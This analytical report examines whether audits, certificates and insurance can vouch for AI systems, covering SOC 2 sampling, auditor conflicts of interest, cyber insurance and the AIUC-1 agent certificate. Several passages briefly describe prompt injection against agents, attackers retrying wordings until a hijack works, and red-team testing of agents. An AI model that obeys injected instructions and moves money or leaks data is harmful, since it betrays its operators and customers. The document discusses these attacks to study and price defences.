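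The auditor then draws a sample from across the period, as Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2* describes. For each sampled change, the auditor looks for the test results and checks that someone other than the author approved the change before its release. An approval dated two hours after release counts as an exception.

Suppose the company made 1,000 changes in the year and 50 of them had no valid approval. An auditor who samples 25 at random has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of finding nothing wrong, and would have to sample 59 to bring that chance below 5%. If only ten changes lacked approval, a sample of 25 would miss all of them 78% of the time. Sampling usually reveals a company that habitually ignores its own rule, but it will probably miss a single careless release, which is enough to cause a large loss.

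Even a perfect result shows only that the approvals took place. The second engineer may have approved a faulty change after reading it carefully, or without reading it. AI products create a further gap, because a supplier's update to its model can change how a company's chatbot behaves even though nobody at the company has changed anything. Unless the company keeps the model version fixed or treats the supplier's updates as its own changes, the new behaviour never goes through the approval process, and the auditor's sample will not include it.

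### What a clean opinion leaves open

The auditor gives "reasonable assurance" that a company met its own commitments under the criteria it chose, so a company that promises its customers little has less to meet. The auditor does not give assurance that the service is safe. METR's auditor, for example, did not assess whether METR's tests of AI models give correct results.

The auditor also does not decide whether the criteria cover the most important risks. The current criteria date from 2017. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that SOC 2's scope does not include risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Ordinary controls still help somewhat. For example, limiting which files an agent can open reduces the damage an attacker can do by hijacking it.

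The AICPA is trying to close this gap with draft criteria it published in October 2026. The new points of focus include model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data and automated decisions. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A Type 2 engagement takes months to produce a report, so insurers may not see many reports under the new criteria before the second half of 2028. Insurers should also read these reports closely, because under the present rules a company need not address every point of focus so long as it meets the criterion in substance (Baker Tilly, *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*). If that stays true, a company could get a clean opinion under the new criteria without testing for prompt manipulation.

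A report also covers only the past. ContractPod's auditor gave the standard warning that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions". Yet the AICPA lets a company display its SOC logo for 12 months from the date of the report. Automation Consultants' report is dated 10 December 2025 but covers a period that ended on 1 October, so the company could display the logo until December 2026, more than 14 months after the last day the audit covered.

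That may be tolerable for a rule about approvals, which changes slowly, but it is much harder to accept for claims about how an AI system behaves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit conclusion about AI can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic audits for slow-moving matters such as governance, additional reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. On this view, SOC 2's method suits part of an AI company, and an insurer needs other evidence for the rest.

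Insurers should also check whether they are allowed to rely on a report. ContractPod's auditor restricted use of the report to customers, business partners, regulators and a few others, and did not mention insurers. An insurer might count as a business partner, but would be wise to confirm this before setting a price.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Zeltser notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, also covers an organisation's routines and not how an AI agent behaves. A certified organisation has to keep policies and reviews in place, and assess its AI systems' risks and effects on people.

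The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two companies that sell software for screening job applicants could both hold the certificate even if one product made twice as many errors as the other. The customer usually sees only a short certificate, whereas a SOC 2 Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and exceptions. An insurer can still use the certificate, because a certified company should have risk assessments and monitoring records on file, which the insurer can request and use to price the cover.

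### Auditors that the audited company pays

SOC 2 has the same issuer-pays conflict as most certificates, because the audited company pays the audit firm, and the firm hopes to be hired again the next year. The best evidence on how much harm this conflict can do comes from factories in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants have hired and paid the auditors. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

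Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
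- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which implies a rate of about 6%. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

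The 29% is a share of all audits, including those of plants that did comply. A plant over the limit therefore had a more than 29% chance of passing, and an insurer would need to know that pass rate to judge how much a certificate is worth.

Some audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules. Much of the difference must therefore come from their incentives, not simply their honesty or skill. The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers only introduced the first three together. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy added to the effect. 3ie, which funds evaluations of this kind, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

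Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Different methods could explain a constant gap, but they do not easily explain one that grows with the fees. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, so the agency evidently had better information than it was publishing.

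Neither case matches SOC 2 exactly. Someone else can repeat a pollution measurement, but a SOC 2 auditor also has to judge whether a control is well designed. The law required plants in Gujarat to buy audits that the regulator barely read, while SOC 2 reports go to customers who may lose money if a report is wrong. These customers should have a stronger reason to demand good work, provided they can recognise it. The conflict of interest can also be greater than in SOC 2. AIUC, for example, writes its own standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

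### Near-identical reports

By 2026 the AICPA was worried about the quality of SOC 2 reports. Dozens of companies now sell software that collects audit evidence automatically, which can save a great deal of work. METR lists one such product among its tools. But *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, describes vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours and refer customers to accounting firms that sign reports in large numbers. Accountants quoted in the article complained of template reports and of auditors who take the client's word instead of testing. These accountants compete with those firms and have an interest in criticizing them, but this kind of fee pressure resembles what Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

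The most serious public case concerns Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold compliance software. In March 2026 an anonymous group alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that merely signed them. According to the group's figures, repeated in Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, including the grammatical errors, and all 259 of the Type 2 reports stated that no security incidents had occurred.

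Delve denies the allegations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports its reply that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the evidence it allegedly pre-filled consisted of standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, still announced that they were moving to rivals.

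The figure about incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. If each company had a 5% chance of an incident serious enough to report, the probability of 259 clean reports would be about two in a million. If the chance were 1%, the probability would be about 7%, and small young companies may have few serious incidents or fail to notice them. The near-identical text is more troubling. Templates could explain why companies describe similar systems in similar words, but not why an auditor's conclusion was written before the auditor had seen any evidence, if the group is right that this happened.

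Whatever the truth about Delve, the AICPA treated mass-produced reports as a wider problem. Every accounting firm that does this work undergoes peer review, in which other accountants check a selection of its engagements. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that checking one SOC 2 engagement is often not enough to reveal the problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five engagements, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Engagements that ignore a client's specific risks do not meet professional standards, and the firm may have to revise its procedures or submit to further checks.

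This should catch the crudest copying, but companies still choose and pay their auditors, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's tests at the client, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to adopt standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. An insurer could start more simply by making random rechecks a condition of cover, since release logs and approval records usually survive for months. It could then pay an engineer to repeat the tests on 25 software changes and compare the results with the auditor's.

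## Cyber insurance: cover tied to declared security controls

Cyber insurance pays for losses from events such as data theft and ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand money to release them. Most cyber insurers ask the customer which security controls it has and rely on the answers. They rarely send an engineer to examine the customer's systems. CSIS describes cyber as the insurance industry's dominant model for what will happen with AI, so how well relying on customers' answers has worked matters for AI insurance too.

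### How an underwriter learns about a customer

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. People who learned that a company had lost their data could now sue it, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace the cyber insurance market back to these policies. They add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers started with data breaches because the reporting laws gave them at least some figures. Companies did not have to report most ransomware attacks, so insurers knew much less about ransomware when they began to cover it.

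An applicant fills in a questionnaire with dozens of questions, such as whether it encrypts its data and installs software updates regularly. A company can truthfully answer yes and still be exposed. It may have set up the encryption badly, or it may use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

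Insurers rely on questionnaires partly because premiums are low. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a $1 million policy would bring in $500 to $5,000 a year. A few days of a security engineer's time could cost that much. Boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection, but a company's network may have thousands of machines to inspect rather than a single boiler. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, many insurers also avoid better methods because they do not want to annoy clients who could buy elsewhere.

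Insurers cannot base premiums on a customer's security if they cannot measure it. Schwarcz and Wolff report that most cyber insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security usually sees little change in its premium.

Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. In May 2021 an attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the United States, for several days. More insurers then began to insist on MFA, according to *Using Multi-Factor Authentication as a Prerequisite to Cyber Liability Coverage* (Farella Braun + Martel, 2022). Insurers have also converged on requiring endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. These requirements give companies a strong reason to adopt controls they lack. But a company that barely meets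 the requirements may pay the same premium as one with far better security, so it has little reason to go further.

Insurers have also started to check security themselves, using software that scans the machines a company exposes to the internet for problems such as programs with known flaws. Trout writes that cyber insurers now scan their policyholders continuously and work with the big cloud providers, which already hold much of the information insurers want. This is a clear improvement on a yearly form. CSIS, however, concludes that the cyber market matured without building the means to verify what customers claimed. Both can be partly right, since a scan from the internet reveals little about what happens behind a company's firewall.

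### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS) made electronics in Decatur, Illinois. In December 2020, attackers broke into its systems with an administrator's username and password. When ICS applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover, it disclosed the attack and said it had since improved its security.

In March 2022 ICS's president signed the application and a separate form that JD Supra (2022) calls a "Multi-Factor Authentication Attestation". The form was the company's own statement, without the independent auditor that a SOC 2 attestation would involve. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), ICS declared that employees and outsiders needed MFA to read email, connect to the network remotely and reach its servers and other equipment.

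The $1 million policy began on 4 April, and ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall" (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). The server that the attackers hit did not have MFA. Travelers refused the claim, and on 6 July it asked a federal court to rescind the policy. Within two months, ICS agreed with Travelers that the policy was "null and void, from its inception" and would pay nobody for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022).

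Rescission goes further than refusing one claim, because the law treats the policy as if it had never existed. The broker Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* explains that American insurers can generally rescind if a false statement was material, which depends on whether the underwriter would have accepted the risk had it known the truth. The statement can be an honest mistake and need not relate to the loss. A company could lose its cover for a stolen laptop because it gave a wrong answer about email logins.

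The case has little weight as a precedent because ICS settled, so no judge decided whether its answers were false or how much the form required. But Lockton, which advises companies on their applications, says insurers are increasingly using incorrect answers to contest claims.

An insurer saves money by checking answers only after a loss. If 2% of customers claim each year, an insurer with 1,000 customers investigates only 20 of them. The threat of rescission also works reasonably well against deliberate liars, because a company that expects to be caught gains nothing from buying the policy. It works much less well against applicants who believe their own wrong answers. A company president may know that staff use MFA for email but not whether it protects every server. If the president wrongly states that it does, the company pays its premiums and discovers the mistake only after an attack.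 Anyone the company has harmed may also go unpaid.

Rescission also gives insurers less reason to check beforehand, because they can escape the loss if the answer turns out to be wrong. An outside scan would probably not have helped ICS, because its internet-facing firewall did have MFA. Checking the login settings on a few servers would have been more likely to reveal the gap.

### Do the controls lower claims?

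The largest recent study, by the insurance broker Marsh, compared clients' answers to its security questionnaire with their claims. Computer Weekly (2025) reports that the data cover thousands of organisations. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event, according to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Companies with MFA that could resist phishing, in which attackers trick staff into giving up their logins, were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than those with weaker MFA. Each additional 25% of computers covered by EDR was associated with a further 10% reduction in the chance of a breach. If those reductions compound, a company with EDR on every machine would be about 34% less likely to suffer a breach than one with none (1 − 0.9⁴).

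These effects are small compared with what an insurer would need to separate good customers from bad ones. A 13% reduction lowers a 2% chance of a $1 million loss to 1.74%, and the expected loss from $20,000 to $17,400. In the earlier example of adverse selection, careless firms were five times as likely to have a loss as careful ones. Small effects are also hard to confirm. At a 2% yearly claim rate, an insurer would need about 43,000 customers who rehearse and another 43,000 who don't for an 80% chance of detecting a 13% reduction in one year's claims. Marsh's announcement gives no margins of error, so its figures may be less certain than they look.

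The figure for rehearsals is also hard to interpret, because rehearsals mainly teach staff what to do after a break-in, not how to prevent one. Marsh suggests that planning encourages better security habits generally. It is at least as likely that well-run companies both rehearse and have fewer breaches. An insurer can use rehearsals to set prices under either explanation, because firms that rehearse are safer customers. But if it requires every customer to rehearse, careless firms may hold the drill and stay careless, and the insurer could then no longer use rehearsals to identify safer customers.

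Something similar may have happened to MFA. In an earlier study from 2023, Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, also matched questionnaires with claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. EDR reduced the likelihood by a factor of 2.23, according to Computer Weekly, which listed MFA among the less effective controls. Yet MFA was one of the three controls insurers recommended most often. According to Insurance Business, the study's explanation was that MFA works only if a company uses it everywhere that matters. Travelers said ICS had not done so.

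*Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reported that companies were now distinguished by how well they used the basic controls rather than by whether they had them. An insurer may therefore learn as little about a customer from its having MFA as from the lenient certifier's pass, even if MFA still prevents a great many attacks.

All of these figures come from a broker that sells cyber insurance, and the companies reported their own controls. Independent evidence is thinner. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examined a British security scheme by reconstructing 45 incidents and considering which controls could have helped. Encryption was relevant in nine incidents, and backups could have limited the damage in nine ransomware cases. These findings are useful for deciding what to put in a standard, but they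 do not show how much any control lowers the chance of a claim, because that would require a comparison with companies that were not attacked.

Insurers' files often don't record which safeguards were in place when an attack happened. Schwarcz and Wolff blame this partly on the lawyers insurers supply after an incident, who sometimes prefer to keep such details out of the record because an opponent could use them in court.

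A company's controls also do little about failures at its suppliers. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) used a language model to read descriptions of cyber claims from 2020 to 2024 and linked more than 5,000 of them to more than 150 shared events. The researchers checked 600 of the model's labels by hand and found four errors. One of the events was the attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and clinics, so a clinic with perfect MFA could still have lost income when its payments stopped.

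### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case that insurers reduce risk in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). As Trout summarises it, an insurer that has already sold a policy gains from every loss it prevents. Lower risk also allows lower premiums, which attract more customers. Insurers can adjust prices, inspect, refuse cover or require precautions, and they sometimes pay for research that benefits everyone. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal government did.

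Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that competition often spoils these incentives. Suppose an insurer spends $8,000 helping a customer reduce its yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1.5%. That cuts expected claims by $5,000 a year, so the spending pays for itself within two years. But when the policy comes up for renewal after a year, a rival that spent nothing can offer a premium based on the lower risk. The first insurer must either match the offer or lose the customer. Either way, it doesn't recover the remaining $3,000, so it may sensibly decide not to spend the money at all.

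Neither side thinks insurers always succeed or always fail, and cyber insurance has become an important test. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to grow the market. Officials hoped insurers would find out which controls worked and reward companies for adopting them, much as fire insurers reward sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that this largely didn't happen. The market grew, but it did far more to help companies pay for incidents and avoid liability than to prevent incidents. They blame poor data, questionnaires that miss technical details, uncertainty about which controls work, and the danger that a single attack could hit many customers. Some insurers reduced liability in ways that could make future attacks more likely. Trout, who disagrees with much of their argument, accepts that insurers' lawyers have sometimes stopped forensic investigators from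 sharing their findings with the attacked company, for fear of creating evidence of negligence.

Trout's main evidence on the other side is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. It rose in 2020 and 2021 and has since fallen. Trout attributes the rise to attackers exploiting the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic. The pandemic is unlikely to be the only cause, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the jump in ransomware claims from 2019.

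A low loss ratio mostly shows that insurers charge enough. If claims stay the same and premiums double, a loss ratio of 70% falls to 35% without any customer becoming safer. Trout accepts that the ratios are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) says that large insured companies are withstanding attacks better, but a trend among insured companies alone doesn't show how much of the improvement insurers caused.

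The MFA requirement is the best example for the insurers' side, but its timing also supports their critics. Insurers became strict only after heavy losses had made cover scarce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) argues that insurers competing for business before 2020 lacked the leverage to demand MFA, and that earlier requirements might have reduced the surge in ransomware.

Schwarcz and Wolff do not measure how secure companies would have been without insurance, so they cannot rule out a modest benefit. There is also little sign that insurance made companies reckless. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach, which leaves the company with a strong reason to take care.

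### Trout's framework

In December 2025, Trout tried to work out when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. He calls this outcome a "net regulatory effect", in which insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout works for AIUC, though he says he did the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

He first asks how badly companies' incentives are distorted without insurance. A company may be too poor to pay for the harm it could cause, expect a government rescue, or underestimate rare disasters. It may also neglect safety research because competitors would share the benefits. Insurers have more to correct where these distortions are large.

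The second step is to ask whether insurers are likely to correct them. Trout expects more effort on large policies, because an insurer can afford to study a customer with a $100 million limit. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do best. Clear and strict liability also helps, since it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres. Prevention is harder when risks change quickly or when criminals respond to the insurance itself, for example by demanding a larger ransom from an insured victim.

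Ordinary cyber insurance does badly on this second step. The policies are often small, the attackers adapt, and many insurers compete for the same customers. Trout therefore explains cyber's poor record much as Schwarcz and Wolff do. He is more hopeful about insurance for rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders. He cites studies finding that pollution insurance helped with disasters such as oil spills but sometimes made matters worse when it covered small, frequent pollution. Nuclear power is his favourite precedent, because its specialist insurers employ engineers and inspect plants.

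For AI, Trout proposes that governments require the few most advanced developers to buy cover for specified catastrophes, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. Developers could not meet the requirement through insurers they own themselves, which he hopes would push them to form a mutual. He expects little from requiring low-limit cover for many ordinary AI products. His employer, AIUC, sells cover for AI agents used by businesses, where many losses are likely to be ordinary rather than catastrophic, so his proposal does not simply promote its product.

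The framework is better as a checklist than as a way to predict results, because some of its factors can have opposite effects. Competition, for instance, can encourage insurers to prevent losses or stop them from paying for prevention, so a reader could use the framework to explain almost any outcome afterwards. Trout acknowledges that it needs more empirical testing. The nuclear comparison is also too favorable to AI, since engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how advanced AI systems might.

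Although their conclusions differ, Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers may have to price AI risks crudely, by size and sector. Trout thinks this would still help, because a developer that deploys its system more widely would pay more and might slow down. That is plausible if premiums are large. But two developers of the same size in the same sector would pay the same premium even if only one had tested its system properly, and a certificate would not lower the careful developer's premium.

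### Which lessons carry over to AI

Self-declared controls would create almost the same problem in AI insurance. An insurer might ask whether a person approves every payment that an AI agent makes. The company could answer yes because its finance department has such a rule, without knowing that the sales team has connected another agent to the refund system. As with ICS, the insurer and the company might discover the error only after a loss. A certificate based on an outside test would be much better evidence than a signature, if it listed the agents tested and the insurer checked that list against the agents in use.

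Dependence on shared suppliers is also a problem for AI insurance, and may be worse there than in cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the most advanced AI models. Selling to different industries would not protect an insurer from a fault in one of those models.

Other difficulties apply more to cyber insurance than to AI insurance. Attackers look for ways around each new defence, whereas a chatbot that invents refund terms does so by accident. Insurers can also test such a system quite cheaply before they sell a policy, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that error rates are less sensitive to share than details of a company's security. Pooled data on AI failures should therefore be easier to collect than cyber data was, but it will go out of date sooner, because the length of task that agents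 can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. For this reason, Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that accidental failures will be much easier to predict, except in narrow uses where an AI system has a long record.

The difference also shrinks when someone attacks the AI system itself. An agent that reads incoming email is exposed to prompt injection from anyone who can send it a message, and an attacker can keep changing the wording until something works, so a test score from last spring may be worth little. Limits on what the agent can do should last longer, as MFA has. If an agent has no access to the payment system, a hijacker can't use it to send money, however they got past the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests minimum standards for such limits, and an insurer could check the limits by looking at the agent's actual permissions.

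The growth of cyber insurance is a weaker guide. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to develop as cyber cover did, and call cyber insurance a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the worldwide market at about $16 billion, so at least one figure must be wrong. Either would show that a market can grow large with limited data. But insurers built the cyber market largely on applicants' revenue, industry and unverified answers, so AI insurance could also grow large without certificates having much effect on the price.

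## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents sold with insurance

Cyber insurers mostly took their customers' word about security and checked it only after a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to check AI agents before selling insurance. It writes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and runs thousands of simulated attacks on each agent submitted for certification. It certifies the agents that meet the standard and arranges insurance for the companies behind them. At its launch in July 2025, AIUC promised that the audit results would determine whether a company could get insurance and at what price, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

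The main customers for AIUC-1 are start-ups that sell agents to banks, hospitals and other large organisations. Before these organisations sign a contract, their security staff want to know whether the agent is safe, and their lawyers want to know who pays if it isn't. The start-up can show them both a certificate and an insurance policy.

### What the standard requires

In July 2026, AIUC set out its current standard in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard has 51 requirements in force across six domains.

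| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach; keep each customer's data separate |
| Security | 10 | Test the agent against prompt injection; prevent unauthorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers, and have outsiders test for them |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations (answers the model makes up); restrict unsafe use of software tools |
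| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve changes; plan for failures; keep logs |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or in making weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company that built the agent should restrict it to approved tools, cap the rate or value of its transactions, and record what it does. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job.

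Having a person approve sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a company can leave it out. Some whole requirements are also optional, including those to flag risky outputs for human review and to let users stop the agent. An insurer therefore can't assume that someone at a certified company checks each refund.

The standard also calls for a cap on transactions but doesn't set its size. Suppose two agents can each pay up to 100 refunds a day, one capped at $200 per refund and the other at $5,000. The first can lose at most $20,000 in a day and the second $500,000, yet both could hold the same certificate. Leaving the size open is partly deliberate. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kvist and Dattani, another of AIUC's founders, Kvist explained that much of the standard concerns disclosure because a hospital and a retailer will accept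 different risks. An insurer would have to find the cap in the full report.

The evidence behind the requirements also varies. Outsiders must test for hallucinations, harmful answers and unsafe tool use at least every three months. But a company can meet the two society requirements by either building guardrails or documenting them. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, where he thinks paperwork alone can satisfy some of the controls.

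### How an agent gets its certificate

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. A company seeking certification first chooses which of its agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps between the company's practices and the standard, and help it close them. AIUC then attacks the agent with test scenarios, and an outside auditor examines the company's controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the audit includes reviewing the agent's production code, settings and logs. BSI also offers the controls audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Finally, AIUC reviews the evidence and issues the certificate.

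The certificate lasts a year, and to keep it, the company must have AIUC retest the agent every quarter. The company being certified pays the fee. Labenz, the podcast's host, guessed that it ran from five figures into six, and Kvist said this was broadly correct. Labenz has invested in AIUC, so he wasn't a neutral interviewer, but he raised the main objections.

AIUC helps companies close gaps, whereas the early Underwriters Laboratories refused to advise manufacturers on fixing products that had failed. This help can make agents safer. Kvist says that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of tests, and that the rate often falls by 90% once the company has added safeguards.

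A fall from 25% to 2.5% might cut claims from ordinary mistakes by a similar proportion, but it helps much less against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). The 2.5% figure may also understate the agent's failure rate, because the company has just fixed the weaknesses that the tester showed it. Labenz raised this problem by citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper in which, as he described it, human attackers eventually beat every defence they faced. Kvist replied that no system is unbreakable and that how much testing is enough depends on judgement and on what customers will pay for.

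AIUC accredits the auditors itself. By contrast, ISO 42001 certifiers answer to outside accreditors, and the accountants' institute governs SOC 2, so for both, someone other than the standard's seller can discipline a careless auditor. Companies seeking AIUC-1 also choose their own auditor, which gives auditors the same incentive to be lenient as in SOC 2.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes software that speaks in realistic voices, and other companies use it to build agents that answer customers' calls. ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1.

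ElevenLabs' agents first went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust enough for business use. The test scenarios came from documented failures such as hallucinations and prompt injection. ElevenLabs published the number of tests but not how many the agents failed, which would matter more to an insurer.

Even a perfect score would leave much uncertainty. If AIUC spread the tests evenly, each category had about 417. An agent that passed all 417 would probably fail fewer than 0.7% of similar tests, at 95% confidence. That calculation treats the tests as independent, but many are probably variations on one another. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC's figure of more than 5,000 scenarios describes coverage, not the number of distinct attack techniques. Mindgard itself sells such tests.

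Dattani argues that test results can substitute for the claims history that insurers lack. Tests show how often and in what way an agent fails, and insurers already know what a data leak or a lawsuit costs. This is a sensible start, but it omits how often customers put the agent in situations like those tested. Suppose an agent takes a million calls a year, fails 1% of hard tests, and costs its owner $500 per failure. If one call in 1,000 is as hard as a test, the insurer should expect ten failures and $5,000 of losses. If one call in 50 is that hard, it should expect 200 failures and $100,000 of losses. The insurer could not learn which rate is right from more testing, but might from a sample of recorded calls. Test scores are more useful for comparing two agents that do the same job, since both face roughly the same mix of calls.

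After the tests and the audit, ElevenLabs received its certificate, which made it eligible for cover. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leakage, and traditional insurers back it. For example, a caller might lose money after an agent misstates a refund policy. Fortune (2025) gave similar examples when AIUC launched, including a sales agent that exposes customers' personal details and a finance assistant that gives the wrong tax information.

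Why You Should Join, a newsletter about start-ups, says AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million and also lists intellectual property and failed tool actions among the covered losses. ElevenLabs has not said what limit it bought or whether its policy includes those two items. Intellectual property coverage is important because most of the generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined involved intellectual property.

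ElevenLabs' announcement also omits the premium, the deductible, the exclusions and the names of the insurers, describing them only as "leading insurers". Mindgard names Beazley, a specialist insurer, as one of AIUC's partners, but attributes this to unspecified media reports. The policy shows that some insurers would accept a risk AIUC had tested, but there is no public record of claims paid under it, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the insurers priced that risk well.

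Calling the policy the world's first for an AI agent also overstates its novelty, because Munich Re was already insuring the performance of AI systems and other start-ups were selling AI liability cover. ElevenLabs itself makes a narrower claim, to be the first with a policy based on this certificate, which is easier to accept.

### How much would AIUC lose?

Zeltser worries most that the company behind the standard and the certificates also sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies. Zeltser also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

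Kvist responded in The Cognitive Revolution interview that Moody's had no direct financial stake in whether its ratings were right and risked only its reputation. He said AIUC's insurance business gives it "skin in the game" because it earns less if certified agents cause losses. Dattani explained that AIUC would work as a managing general agent, a firm that designs policies and selects customers on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay claims with their own money and would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so large losses would leave AIUC with much less, or nothing.

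A hypothetical example shows how much discipline this provides. Suppose AIUC's policies bring in $10 million of premiums in a year, with $5 million of claims and $3 million of expenses, leaving a profit of $2 million. If AIUC takes 30% of the profit and no other commission, which would give it a large stake, it earns $600,000.

| Extra claims that year | AIUC loses | Its insurers lose | AIUC's share |
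|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | $700,000 | 30% |
| $10 million | $600,000 | $9.4 million | 6% |
| $50 million | $600,000 | $49.4 million | 1.2% |

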